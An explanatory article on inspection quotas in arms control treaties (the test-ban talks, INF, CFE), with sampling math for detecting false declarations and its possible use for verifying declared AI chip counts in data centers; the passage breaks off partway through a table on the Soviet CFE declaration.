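# Annual on-site inspection quotas in the INF, CFE and New START treaties, and what such quotas would mean for counting AI chips

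## What an inspection quota is and how a sample tests a declaration

An inspection quota is the maximum number of on-site inspections an arms control treaty allows in a set period, usually a year. Three treaties used such quotas. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and Warsaw Pact countries could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and their warheads. No treaty of this kind covers artificial intelligence, though researchers have proposed inspecting the data centers where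 AI chips run. Under a quota, those inspectors would face the same problem as military inspectors, who visit a handful of sites a year and have to draw conclusions about everything the other side owns.

### Declarations, satellites and visits

Each of the three treaties depends on a declaration, a party's official statement of what it holds and where, which inspections then check. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, head of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, said of New START's 1991 predecessor that "the heart of START really is the information exchange." A place listed in the declaration is called a declared site. Under the CFE treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* (1990), a declared site includes everything inside its outer boundary, plus the firing ranges, maintenance areas and railroad loading points where equipment limited by the treaty is routinely present.

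States also monitor each other with national technical means, their own satellites and other remote sensors, which they would run with or without a treaty. Inspections under the 1991 START treaty served mainly to confirm information already supplied by satellites, data exchanges and notifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Inspectors can look inside a shed or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, which satellites cannot do, but only where the host lets them in. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how the two methods work together against cheating. Inspections at declared bases push illegal weapons elsewhere, so the cheating state needs a second, secret set of support facilities, which satellites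 may spot.

Routine visits to declared sites became known as quota inspections because a treaty limits their number. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) notes that inspectors would typically visit only some bases each year, which they would pick from the official database. The CFE protocol gives each state a passive quota, the number of inspections it must accept, and an active quota, the number it may carry out. The distinction mattered among the more than twenty CFE states because several of them might want to inspect the same army. It hardly matters in a treaty between two parties, since one side's active quota is the other's passive quota.

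Surprise partly makes up for the small number of inspections. In a short-notice inspection, the team gives notice of its visit hours or a few days ahead, flies to a point of entry (an airport or other place through which inspectors must enter the country), and only then names the site. Based on INF practice, the Congressional Budget Office expected the host to get no more than about nine hours' warning of which base the team had chosen. Pre-inspection restrictions then freeze the movement of items at that base. States sometimes gave up some of this surprise to save money, as when the Soviet Union flew many of its INF inspectors to the United States on Aeroflot, its commercial airline.

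### Why states cap the visits

The main reason to cap inspections is probably the need to protect secrets from the inspectors, rather than the cost of the inspections themselves. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a single short-notice inspection at a US base at roughly $10,000 to $35,000 for personnel and $8,000 to $80,000 for transport, in 1990 dollars. These are small sums in a defense budget, and protecting secrets costs far more. The US government reportedly spent about $100 million on communications security near the Utah missile plant where Soviet monitors kept a permanent post under the INF Treaty, to keep them from picking up unrelated information. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that preparing some tens of American sites for possible START inspections might cost a few hundred million dollars, and preparing many hundreds might cost tens of billions.

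Inspections also disrupt the site being inspected. A base that has frozen its movements and assigned officers as escorts is not doing its normal work, and a private factory has customers to supply. This concern influenced what CFE negotiators chose to count. Some NATO countries wanted the treaty to cover the Soviet Mi-26, a heavy transport helicopter. *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that the idea was dropped partly because sites holding only a few Mi-26s would have become open to inspection, and the number of inspections would have had to rise.

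Because inspections are reciprocal, these burdens limit how many a state will demand. A state that wants fifty visits a year has to host fifty, or explain why the other side should accept a worse bargain. The CFE protocol gave every party the same percentage rule for calculating its quota, and the two-party treaties gave both sides the same number. Inspectors would prefer more visits. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that more inspections are better, all other things being equal, but added that other things never are equal. It could find no general way to calculate the right number, but made an exception for inspectors who repeatedly examine random samples of missiles at declared sites, because the probabilities there can be calculated.

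### The chance of catching a false declaration

Suppose a state declares many sites and a share *f* of the declarations is false. An inspector who visits one site at random misses the cheating with probability 1 − *f*. After *n* random visits the chance of having missed every time is about (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the detection probability, the chance that at least one visit finds a false declaration, is about

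1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

The formula is approximate because it treats each visit as a fresh draw from the whole list. Real inspectors do not usually return to a site that they have just checked, and each honest site they cross off makes the next draw slightly more likely to hit a false one. With *N* sites, *D* of them false, the exact (hypergeometric) result is

1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the number of ways to pick *n* sites that are all honest, divided by the number of ways to pick any *n* sites.

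If 10 of 100 sites have false declarations and inspectors visit 10 sites at random, the chance that the first visit is clean is 90/100. If it is, the chance that the second is also clean is 89/99, and so on down to 81/91 for the tenth. The product of these chances is 0.33, so the inspectors have a 67 percent chance of catching at least one false declaration. The approximation gives 65 percent. The table shows the exact result for other amounts of cheating.

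| False sites among 100 | 10 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 99% |

The length of the list matters little when the share of false declarations stays the same. Ten random visits have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one false site if 10 of 100 sites are false, and a 65 percent chance if 100 of 1,000 are. But if the cheat needs only a fixed number of false sites, a longer list makes them harder to find. With 10 false sites among 1,000, ten visits find at least one about one time in ten. Inspectors can improve their chances by repeating the visits. In the 100-site example, if the same ten sites stay false and the inspectors draw ten sites afresh each year, the chance of finding at least one rises to 89 percent by the end of the second year.

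This calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes a false declaration on arrival. If a visit to a false site exposes it only 80 percent of the time, the approximate formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.8*f*)^*n*, and ten visits with a tenth of the sites false give about a 57 percent chance of detection. The calculation also assumes that the host cannot interfere with the draw. A host who can guess the next site, or empty it in time, reduces the detection probability without changing *f*. Random choice counters the guessing, and short notice and the movement freeze counter the emptying. Dresher (1962), in the RAND study *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, started from this problem of an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items while the other side may tamper with the population they come from. The problem grew into a branch of game theory, which Avenhaus, von Stengel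 and Zamir (1995) surveyed in *Inspection Games*, including how an inspector with few visits should use them and what the inspector gains by announcing a strategy and sticking to it.

No formula settles how high the detection probability should be. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (Strait and Sicherman, 2008), which was evidently written while the treaty was still under negotiation despite its catalog date, lists the choices that come first: how likely detection should be, how great a risk of falsely accusing an honest state is tolerable, how much intrusion a better check is worth, how far to rely on allies' inspections, and how large a violation would matter militarily. The last choice fixes the *f* in the formula. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials in the 1970s asked for high confidence of detecting militarily significant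 violations in time to respond, and the Reagan administration later wanted to detect lesser ones too. A lower *f* means more visits. Deterrence may allow fewer, since a government that fears exposure may hold back even when detection is far from certain. Whether a 67 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a government depends on what it stands to gain and what happens to it if caught.

### Three tasks that need different samples

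Detecting cheating, estimating a total and finding a hidden site are different tasks, and a quota that suits one can be nearly useless for another.

Inspectors need to find only one false declaration, because a single confirmed case is enough to start a dispute. The number of visits needed depends on how widely the state has cheated. If the declarations for 10 of 100 sites are false, 20 visits give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, inspectors need 90 visits for the same chance.

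Estimating a total from a sample is harder than catching a false declaration. If ten random visits among 100 sites all match the declaration, inspectors still cannot rule out, at the customary 95 percent confidence level, that as many as 24 of the sites are falsely declared. Estimates are less reliable when sites differ in size. If five large depots hold half of all the equipment and the other 95 sites share the rest evenly, a random draw of ten sites misses all five depots 58 percent of the time. An inspector who scaled up from such a draw would arrive at about half the true total. The Congressional Research Service wrote that inspectors under New START would not use ten visits a year to calculate how many warheads Russia had deployed, but that random visits on short notice had some chance of catching a missile that carried more than its declared number.

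Sampling from the list of declared sites cannot find undeclared ones, however many visits the treaty allows. Several treaties therefore provide for challenge inspections, which are visits to areas that are not declared sites, usually after satellites or informants have raised a suspicion. The Congressional Budget Office thought that a state might request some of these visits without any suspicion, to keep the other side guessing about what the requesting state's intelligence services knew. Picking places at random would achieve little else. The Asan Institute, a South Korean research organization, ran detection calculations for North Korea with 159 critical and secondary weapons sites in one version and 11,000 or 14,000 underground sites in others. If ten prohibited facilities lay among 14,000 candidates, ten random visits would find at least one less than 1 percent of the time.

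Inspectors are more likely to catch cheating if they can monitor several stages of a weapon's life. The Office of Technology Assessment's follow-up report, *Verification Technologies* (1991), describes a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory method that maps every step a cheat would have to take, from making components to deployment, and estimates the chance of escaping detection at each. Small chances of detection add up, so five steps with an independent 20 percent chance each give 67 percent overall. Ten random visits among 100 sites, ten of them falsely declared, give the same figure, but that result follows from random selection, while the chances at each step are expert guesses.

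### Strata and stages

Inspectors could improve the estimate by treating the five large depots separately. In a stratified sample, they sort the sites into groups of similar ones, called strata, and draw a separate sample from each. They might visit all five depots and spend the other five visits on the remaining 95 sites. They would then count half the equipment directly and estimate only the other half. Chemical weapons inspections use a related method. Sengupta and Hassan (2018) describe how the Chemical Weapons Convention groups industrial plants by the kind of chemical they make, from substances with almost no peaceful use to those that industry uses in bulk, and adds randomly selected visits to plants that make other chemicals but could switch to these.

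Stratification determines how visits are spread over sites, but inspectors must still choose what to examine at each one. A two-stage sample first selects sites and then selects items within each of them. Under New START, inspectors checking warheads chose a base and then a missile on it. Nuclear inspectors also sample in two stages at a pool of spent reactor fuel, where they can measure many fuel pins from a few assemblies or a few pins from many. These two plans can take the same amount of work but give different odds of detection. Items in one place tend to be alike because the same people stored them and filled in the same form, so the hundredth item at one site usually adds less information than the first item at another.

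Inspection quotas might apply to AI chips because chips can be counted and sit in buildings a state could declare. Companies that train the largest AI models install tens of thousands of specialized processors in data centers, and a government could in principle list each building and the number of chips in it, much as the Soviet Union listed its missile bases. Inspectors with a fixed number of visits would choose which buildings to visit, then which chips to check. A missile base holds few enough missiles for a team to look at a good part of them, and a CFE team had up to 48 hours to count tanks at a declared site. One large data center, by contrast, can hold more chips than all the tanks the CFE treaty allowed in Europe, and each chip is small enough to carry in one hand. A team that cannot look at all of them has to sample inside the building as well.

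## From the test-ban dispute to the INF Treaty, 1958–2001

Governments argued over annual inspection quotas thirty years before the INF Treaty set one. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and disagreement over the number of on-site inspections per year became one of the main obstacles.

### The test-ban quota

Most of the dispute was over underground tests, because scientists in the late 1950s could not always tell a small explosion from a small earthquake on a seismometer. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide when a suspicious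 tremor justified an on-site inspection.

Soviet negotiators at first wanted a veto over inspections. A fixed quota offered a possible solution, since a host that knows the yearly maximum can more easily give up the right to refuse a particular visit. American diplomats discussing a quota idea linked to British prime minister Harold Macmillan reported in the State Department's *Telegram Supnu 401 From Geneva* that the Soviet side would drop its veto if the parties agreed on a quota. Almost ten months into the talks, Senator Humphrey (1959) told the US Senate that the number of inspections was the only undecided issue that was a real obstacle to agreement.

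The two sides disagreed about what the number should represent. In a US paper hosted by ICAAD, officials rejected a quota "based on a purely political decision" and wanted one that followed from scientific facts and detection capabilities. According to Burr and Montford, the usual American figure of 20 a year was based on sampling 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. The usual Soviet figure was three. Premier Nikita Khrushchev held that anything more amounted to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the diplomatic record. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position."

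The offers moved closer together but did not meet. The figures below come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Kennedy's published *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), the State Department's digest, and an April 1963 newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | Western figure, visits per year | Soviet figure, visits per year |
|---|---|---|
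| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 30 spread over seven years, or about 4 | 2 or 3, with a hint of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | a partial ban without inspections | none |

An informal conversation without an interpreter made matters worse in late 1962. The American negotiator Arthur Dean recalled offering a Soviet deputy foreign minister eight to ten inspections, but the Soviet side believed he had offered two to four. Khrushchev then accepted the lower range as if it were an American proposal, and Soviet negotiators kept citing it after Kennedy had corrected them. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five, provided that the two sides agreed on how the visits would work. The public offer of seven carried a similar condition, as the American delegate told the Geneva disarmament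 committee.

The negotiators also argued about where the visits could go. Khrushchev seemed to want them only in earthquake zones. Kennedy answered that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious and ought to be open to inspection. American diplomats had already suggested dividing the quota by zone, a form of the stratified sampling described in the previous section, with possibly three visits a year for the seismically quiet interior of the Soviet Union (State Department, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*).

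The detection formula gives a rough idea of how much the difference between seven visits and three mattered. Suppose that five of 100 unidentified events in a year were secret tests, and that inspectors picked events at random and recognized a test whenever they visited one. Twenty visits would catch at least one test 68 percent of the time, seven visits 31 percent and three visits 14 percent. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events, so these figures understate their chances. The Kennedy administration treated eight to ten visits as enough to deter cheating. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara conceded that the American position carried some risk but thought that having no test ban was riskier. Dresher's study of inspection sampling appeared in 1962, while the talks were stalled.

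When the last round of talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits. The negotiators then finished a different treaty in ten days, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The parties no longer needed a quota because it was meant to police underground tests, which the treaty did not ban. Both superpowers continued to test underground routinely.

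### A visit to every declared site

The United States kept proposing on-site inspections, but few agreements with the Soviet Union included them until the late 1980s. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, gives the 1986 Stockholm Document as an early exception. The document let each state make one challenge inspection a year of a large military exercise in the opposing alliance, and only five took place in 1987. The INF Treaty, which entered into force on June 1, 1988, allowed the two sides more than 340 visits in its first year.

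The treaty provided for several kinds of visit and put an annual cap on only one of them. Its text, in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, starts with baseline inspections, which are visits early in a treaty's life to check the first declaration. Between 30 and 90 days after entry into force, each side could inspect every missile base and support facility that the other had declared, except missile production plants. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States 31. (A later American count gives 133 Soviet sites.)

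American teams made 114 baseline inspections covering 129 Soviet sites between July 1 and August 29, 1988, and Soviet teams made 31. The only Soviet site without a baseline inspection was the missile plant at Votkinsk, where the United States stationed permanent monitors. The first American team went to an SS-20 missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, and finished in about eight hours. It checked missiles, launchers and support equipment against the declared numbers and wrote a joint report with its Soviet escorts. At six sites where the Soviet Union was to destroy missiles, another American team measured one randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of equipment of each type. Later teams used these measurements to identify items of the same types elsewhere.

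The baseline inspections strained the new agency. During the 60 days, the US Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in Siberia, and at times fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 staff were in Washington. But inspecting every site removed sampling error. If ten of 130 declarations had been false, a random sample of 20 sites would have had an 82 percent chance of including at least one of them, while visits to every site would have included all ten. The CFE Treaty's baseline later covered only a sample of units.

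Two other kinds of visit had no annual cap because their number depended on the host's schedule for destroying missiles and closing bases. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles at a few designated sites. When a side closed a base, the other had 60 days to come and confirm that the missiles, launchers and special structures were gone.

### Short-notice visits under the quota

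The quota applied to short-notice inspections. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. The eligible sites were declared missile bases and support facilities, such as repair shops, storage depots and test ranges. Closed bases stayed on the list for the full 13 years, even after the Soviet Union converted some of them for longer-range missiles. The list excluded missile production plants, as well as the sites where missiles were destroyed while those sites were operating. The treaty did not provide for challenge inspections, so inspectors could not visit undeclared sites.

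Neither side could use more than half of its yearly quota in any one allied country that hosted the missiles, which at first meant ten inspections a year. West Germany had the most to gain from this rule, since it held six of the twelve American sites in Europe. The cap did not apply to the territory of the United States or the Soviet Union.

The timetable comes from the treaty's Protocol on Inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, and from Harahan's account of how the teams applied it.

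| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The inspecting side announces its arrival but not the site | at least 16 hours before landing |
| The team leader names the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing |
| The host brings the team to the site | within 9 hours |
| The host briefs the team | up to 1 hour |
| The team inspects | up to 24 hours, plus 8 if the escort agrees |
| Both sides complete the report | up to 4 hours |

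A team had at most ten inspectors, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language. It could split into groups of two or more and look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher. It brought tape measures, scales, flashlights, compasses and two Polaroid cameras, but only the escorts could take pictures. In the first three years, no team used the eight-hour extension.

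The host always had some idea of where the inspectors were going. In the United States and the Soviet Union, a team had to land at the point of entry nearest to its site, so an arrival at Ulan-Ude ruled out the bases near Moscow. In smaller countries, the landing point could reveal the exact site. Italy had one American missile base, at Comiso in Sicily, so a Soviet team that announced a flight to Rome effectively revealed its site at least 20 hours before the team leader formally named it. Surprise was greatest in the western Soviet Union, where a team landing in Moscow could choose among 72 missile bases and support facilities.

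After each quota inspection, the team had to return to its point of entry and leave the country within 24 hours, while baseline teams could go straight on to another site. Neither side could inspect more than one active site and one closed site under the quota at the same time.

The same quota of 20 visits a year could reach about 15 percent of the 130 Soviet sites and about 65 percent of the 31 American ones, because the United States kept its missiles on fewer and larger bases. If American inspectors had chosen sites at random each year, quota visits would have missed about 60 percent of the Soviet sites over the first three years and about a fifth over all 13. The baseline and closing visits filled most of that gap while missiles remained.

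### What the inspectors did and what they disputed

Each side used all 60 of its short-notice visits in the first three years. The table combines Harahan's figures for that period with totals from the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). A baseline visit to a site that had already closed counted as the site's closing inspection, so the first two rows may overlap.

| Type of visit | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
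|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1988 | 114 | 31 |
| Closing of sites, 1988–1991 | 133 | 31 |
| Short-notice, first three years | 60 | 60 |
| All types, 1988–2001 | 851 | 540 |

Even if each side used its full quota of 185 short-notice visits, these made up no more than 22 percent of American inspections and 34 percent of Soviet and successor-state inspections. Most of what the inspectors learned about the missiles came from visits outside the quota.

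Under the protocol, an inspector who could not make sense of a building or an object asked the escort to explain it. If the answer did not settle the matter, the escort photographed the object with the inspectors' camera, each side kept a print, and the question went into the report. The two governments could then drop it or take it to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva. After about 150 inspections, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, told a Latvian reporter that the two sides were carrying out the treaty "irreproachably," according to Harahan.

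The hardest technical problem came from the SS-25, a missile whose range of 10,500 kilometers put it outside the treaty. The Soviet Union was turning some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Both missiles traveled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister could hide an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the negotiators agreed to use neutron detectors to tell them apart.

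In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type. At a converted base, inspectors could then take a reading from each canister, and if it differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open that canister. After all the readings, inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened. Checking every canister with the instrument took little effort but was imperfect, and the random opening discouraged the host from relying on fooling the instrument. Inspectors sampled in two stages, first choosing a base and then a canister.

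### Permanent monitoring at a factory gate

Short-notice teams could not enter missile production plants. This posed a particular risk at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, where a Soviet plant had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like one from a banned missile. The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors there around the clock to watch the gate, patrol the perimeter and X-ray what came out. The United States had no comparable plant in operation, so the Soviet Union received the right to monitor a former plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

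The resident inspectors at Votkinsk watched the gate of a single factory at all times, whereas a short-notice team could visit any of a hundred places for only a day. The right to permanent monitoring ran for up to 13 years, but would lapse earlier if, after the second year, neither side assembled such a missile for 12 consecutive months.

### Fewer visits once the limit was zero

The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and finished in May 1991. The quota then fell from 20 visits a year to 15, and later to 10. The list of eligible sites did not shrink with it, because closed bases remained subject to inspection. The inspectors' task did change, and Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, describes the later visits as a check that neither side was rebuilding its missile force.

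A ban is easier to verify than a ceiling. Under the INF Treaty, each side could still keep deployed intermediate-range missiles carrying up to 180 warheads after 29 months, and it had until the end of the third year to destroy them. A Soviet base with nine SS-20s accounted for 27 of those warheads. Inspectors could compare the nine missiles with the number declared for the base, but to check the 180-warhead ceiling they would have needed the totals from all the other bases as well. After the third year, a single SS-20 at any site was a violation, so inspectors no longer had to estimate a total. The counting rules also made it harder to hide missiles in pieces. An empty SS-20 canister counted as a missile unless the host could prove that it was empty, and for missiles stored in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a whole missile.

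Even under a limit of zero, a small violation is hard to find. Ten random visits among 130 sites would find a single hidden missile about 8 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for 20 visits. Larger violations would be easier to detect. If a government had put missiles back at ten of its 130 old sites, 20 random visits would have found at least one of them 82 percent of the time, and 10 visits 56 percent. Two years of 10 visits each would raise the chance to 81 percent, so inspectors with the lower quota would have needed about one more year to reach similar odds. That delay may have been acceptable because a usable missile force also needs trained crews, flight tests and factories, which both sides monitored with satellites and at the Votkinsk gate. A government that cheated would also have had good reason to avoid the old bases, since inspectors could visit them.

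Lajoie expected the later visits to be infrequent because "the missiles are all destroyed and the bases are empty." The visits continued after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, which left sites open to inspection in six new countries. Four of these, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, took an active part in carrying out the treaty.

### The end of the inspections and of the treaty

The right to inspect, including the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna, ended on May 31, 2001, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. After inspections ended, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance. Either side could still raise complaints in the Special Verification Commission.

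The treaty ended in a dispute over a new missile. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range that the treaty banned. American officials raised the issue with Congress in 2011 and with Russia in 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Russia denied the violation and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew on August 2, 2019. Even if the treaty's old inspection quota had still been in force, it would probably not have settled the matter, because it opened only declared sites and Russia could have kept a new missile anywhere else.

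## CFE: a quota set as a share of declared units, 1990–2023

The CFE Treaty covered many more places than the INF Treaty had. Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed it in Paris on November 19, 1990, and by February 1991 they had declared 3,406 objects of verification, according to SIPRI. The Soviet Union declared 910 of these and Germany 470. The treaty based its inspection quotas on these objects, which were typically regiments, independent battalions, storage sites or airfields holding equipment limited by the treaty.

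American INF inspectors had reached nearly all of 130 Soviet sites in 60 days, but the CFE negotiators agreed that there were too many declared sites to visit each one in the treaty's first 120 days, according to the official American history of the CFE inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. They also agreed that a full check was unnecessary, since a sample could test whether a state had reported its forces accurately. They made each state liable for visits equal to 20 percent of its declared objects during those 120 days.

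### Counting units or counting weapons

The two alliances had argued for months about how to calculate the quotas. NATO wanted a formula based on a country's area and the amount of treaty-limited equipment there, while the Warsaw Pact wanted one based on the number of military units, storage sites and training camps. Independent estimates cited by SIPRI suggested that NATO's formula would produce about 350 visits a year to NATO facilities and 800 to Warsaw Pact ones. Soviet officers calculated that NATO's plan for the opening period, with five teams a day each visiting two or three objects, would have allowed 1,200 to 1,800 visits in the Soviet Union alone. NATO officials answered that the Warsaw Pact formula would distort the quotas, because some states spread small arsenals over many sites while others kept large arsenals at a few.

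The treaty used the unit of counting the Warsaw Pact wanted, but with higher percentages, as NATO wanted. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, had said visits to 7 or 8 percent of the objects would be enough. To meet NATO's concerns, he offered 15 percent for the opening period, 10 percent for the reductions, 15 percent to check their results and 10 percent a year after that. The treaty set these figures at 20, 10, 20 and 15 percent.

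Houser (1990) observed in *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a study for the US Department of Energy, that both alliances, and NATO especially, wanted the least intrusive verification possible. The United States had proposed putting inspectors at hundreds of arms factories, but dropped the idea in January 1990 after several allies objected.

### Four periods, four rates

The *Protocol on Inspection* sets a different rate for each stage of the treaty. The table applies these rates to an imaginary state with 1,000 declared objects.

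| Period | Passive quota | Visits for 1,000 objects | Challenge inspections within that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 200 | up to 30 |
| Next three years, during reductions | 10% a year | 100 a year | up to 15 a year |
| Following 120 days | 20% | 200 | up to 30 |
| Rest of the treaty's life | 15% a year | 150 a year | up to 34 a year |

The rate is highest in the two 120-day periods because inspectors check a new set of figures in each, first the initial declaration and then the forces that remain after three years of reductions. The rate is low in between because inspectors could also watch the other side destroy or convert its equipment during those years, with no quota and no right of refusal for the host, according to the US government's commentary on the protocol, which appears online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the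 Protocol on Inspection*.

If inspectors chose the object for each visit at random, each object would have about a 53 percent chance of at least one visit in the first 44 months. After that, it would be visited about once every seven years on average.

A percentage quota works better for long lists than a fixed number of visits, because the number of visits grows with the list. Under the 20 percent rule, inspectors have a one-in-five chance of visiting any given false object, however long the list is. If a state declared ten false objects, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 90 percent whether the list had 100 objects or 1,000. Short lists produce few visits, so a state with 40 declared AI data centers would have to accept only eight in the first 120 days and six a year in the long run.

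SIPRI thought the CFE inspection quotas were adequate for finding militarily significant violations. Western experts were then coming to agree that a state would have to exceed its limits by 20 to 30 percent to gain a military advantage. If a state tried to hide an excess of just 10 percent in 1 percent of its units, each of those units would hold about ten times its permitted equipment, and SIPRI expected other means of monitoring to detect that.

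### How large should the first sample be?

For the American side, Strait and Sicherman used decision analysis to study the baseline quota, meaning how many declared Warsaw Pact bases NATO countries should have the right to visit. Decision analysis compares options by their likely results and the value a decision-maker places on each result. The published abstract lists four policy choices that affected the number but does not give the number they recommended.

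An honest base would sometimes hold more or fewer tanks than it had declared, because tanks went away for repair and units moved for training. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as a violation would accuse honest states. Overlooking small mismatches would reduce these false accusations, but inspectors would then miss small violations and might need more visits to be confident of finding a real one.

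Intrusion was a practical concern for NATO because it had more objects than the Warsaw Pact and would receive more visits under an equal percentage. By SIPRI's count, the 20 percent rule came to 380 visits to NATO's objects and 301 to the Warsaw Pact's.

The number of visits needed depended heavily on how large a violation had to be to matter militarily. If 150 of 1,500 objects were falsely declared, 22 random visits would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 15 were, inspectors would need about 210 visits for the same chance. The treaty's 20 percent rate allowed 300 visits, enough for either case if the allies pooled them. The remaining choice in the analysis was how far the United States should rely on its allies' inspections, and NATO had to settle this when it shared out the visits in 1992.

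### Challenge inspections and other limits

The treaty let a state ask to inspect an area of up to 65 square kilometers, no more than 16 kilometers across, outside the declared sites. The host had two hours to accept or refuse. If it refused, it had to give reasonable assurance that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty, and the refused request did not count against the quota. Some experts had wanted unlimited challenge inspections of this kind. The negotiators capped them at 15 percent of the declared-site quota, rising to 23 percent in the final period, and counted each one against that quota.

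Inspectors therefore had to choose between checking the declaration and looking for what it left out. In the 1,000-object example, a full set of 30 challenge inspections would leave 170 visits for declared sites. States could also use leftover challenge visits at declared sites. The American commentary described this as important because hosts could refuse challenges, and added that a state that kept refusing would be acting in bad faith.

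Further rules limited who could inspect and how fast:

- No state had to accept more than half its yearly quota from any one other state. The main effect was on the Soviet Union, which owned about 60 percent of the Eastern group's objects but claimed only 50 percent of the group's active quota for the opening period.
- A state could make up to five visits a year to a member of its own group, and these counted against the host's quota. SIPRI calculated that Warsaw Pact members could in theory have used up 150 visits a year on one another, although the treaty forbade them to do this as a way of evading NATO inspections.
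- A host had to admit only two inspection teams at once, or a number equal to 2 percent of the planned visits if that was greater. With 200 planned visits, this meant four teams. The Soviet Union had to accept no more than two in any one military district.
- A team could stay in the country for 48 hours for its first visit plus 36 hours for each further one, up to ten days in all. Six visits would give it nine and a half days.

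Even with the limit on simultaneous teams, inspectors had time to use the whole quota. Four teams working throughout the 120 days could spend an average of 2.4 days on each of 200 visits. But they could not check many bases on the same day, and same-day checks would have been a good way to stop a host from moving the same tanks between bases ahead of the inspectors.

Short notice made such movements harder. The inspecting state announced its arrival at least 36 hours ahead, and the team named the site it would inspect between one and 16 hours after reaching the point of entry. The host then had up to nine hours (15 in difficult terrain) to bring the inspectors there, and six hours to prepare the site.

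### Fewer units, fewer visits

A percentage quota gives a state a reason to declare fewer objects, which it can do without lying. The protocol counted a training establishment only if units there trained with at least 30 pieces of limited equipment, or more than 12 of one kind. A battalion based within 15 kilometers of its regiment's headquarters could count as part of the regiment. A regiment that gave up its last armored vehicle no longer counted as an object. In the opening period, every five objects a state removed from its list would mean one fewer visit.

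The first Soviet declaration listed far fewer objects than other governments had expected. In early October 1990, Grinevsky told fellow diplomats in Vienna that the Soviet Union would have 1,600 objects when it signed the treaty and about 1,500 after the reductions, according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists website. When the parties exchanged data on November 18, the Soviet figure was 895, revised to 910 in February. With the quota at 20 percent of declared objects, the Soviet Union would have to accept about 180 visits in the opening period, instead of the 320 that Grinevsky's figure implied.

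Soviet officials explained part of the difference at the first session of the Joint Consultative Group, the body the treaty set up to settle disputes. SIPRI's account gives numbers for three of the changes.

| Reason for the shorter Soviet list | Objects |
|---|---|
| Chemical, communications and control units gave up all their limited equipment | 360 |
| Regiments and battalions in Eastern Europe had already sent theirs away | 120 |
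| Other sites dropped out because of the withdrawals from Eastern Europe | 80 |
| Left to explain, if the categories do not overlap | 145 |

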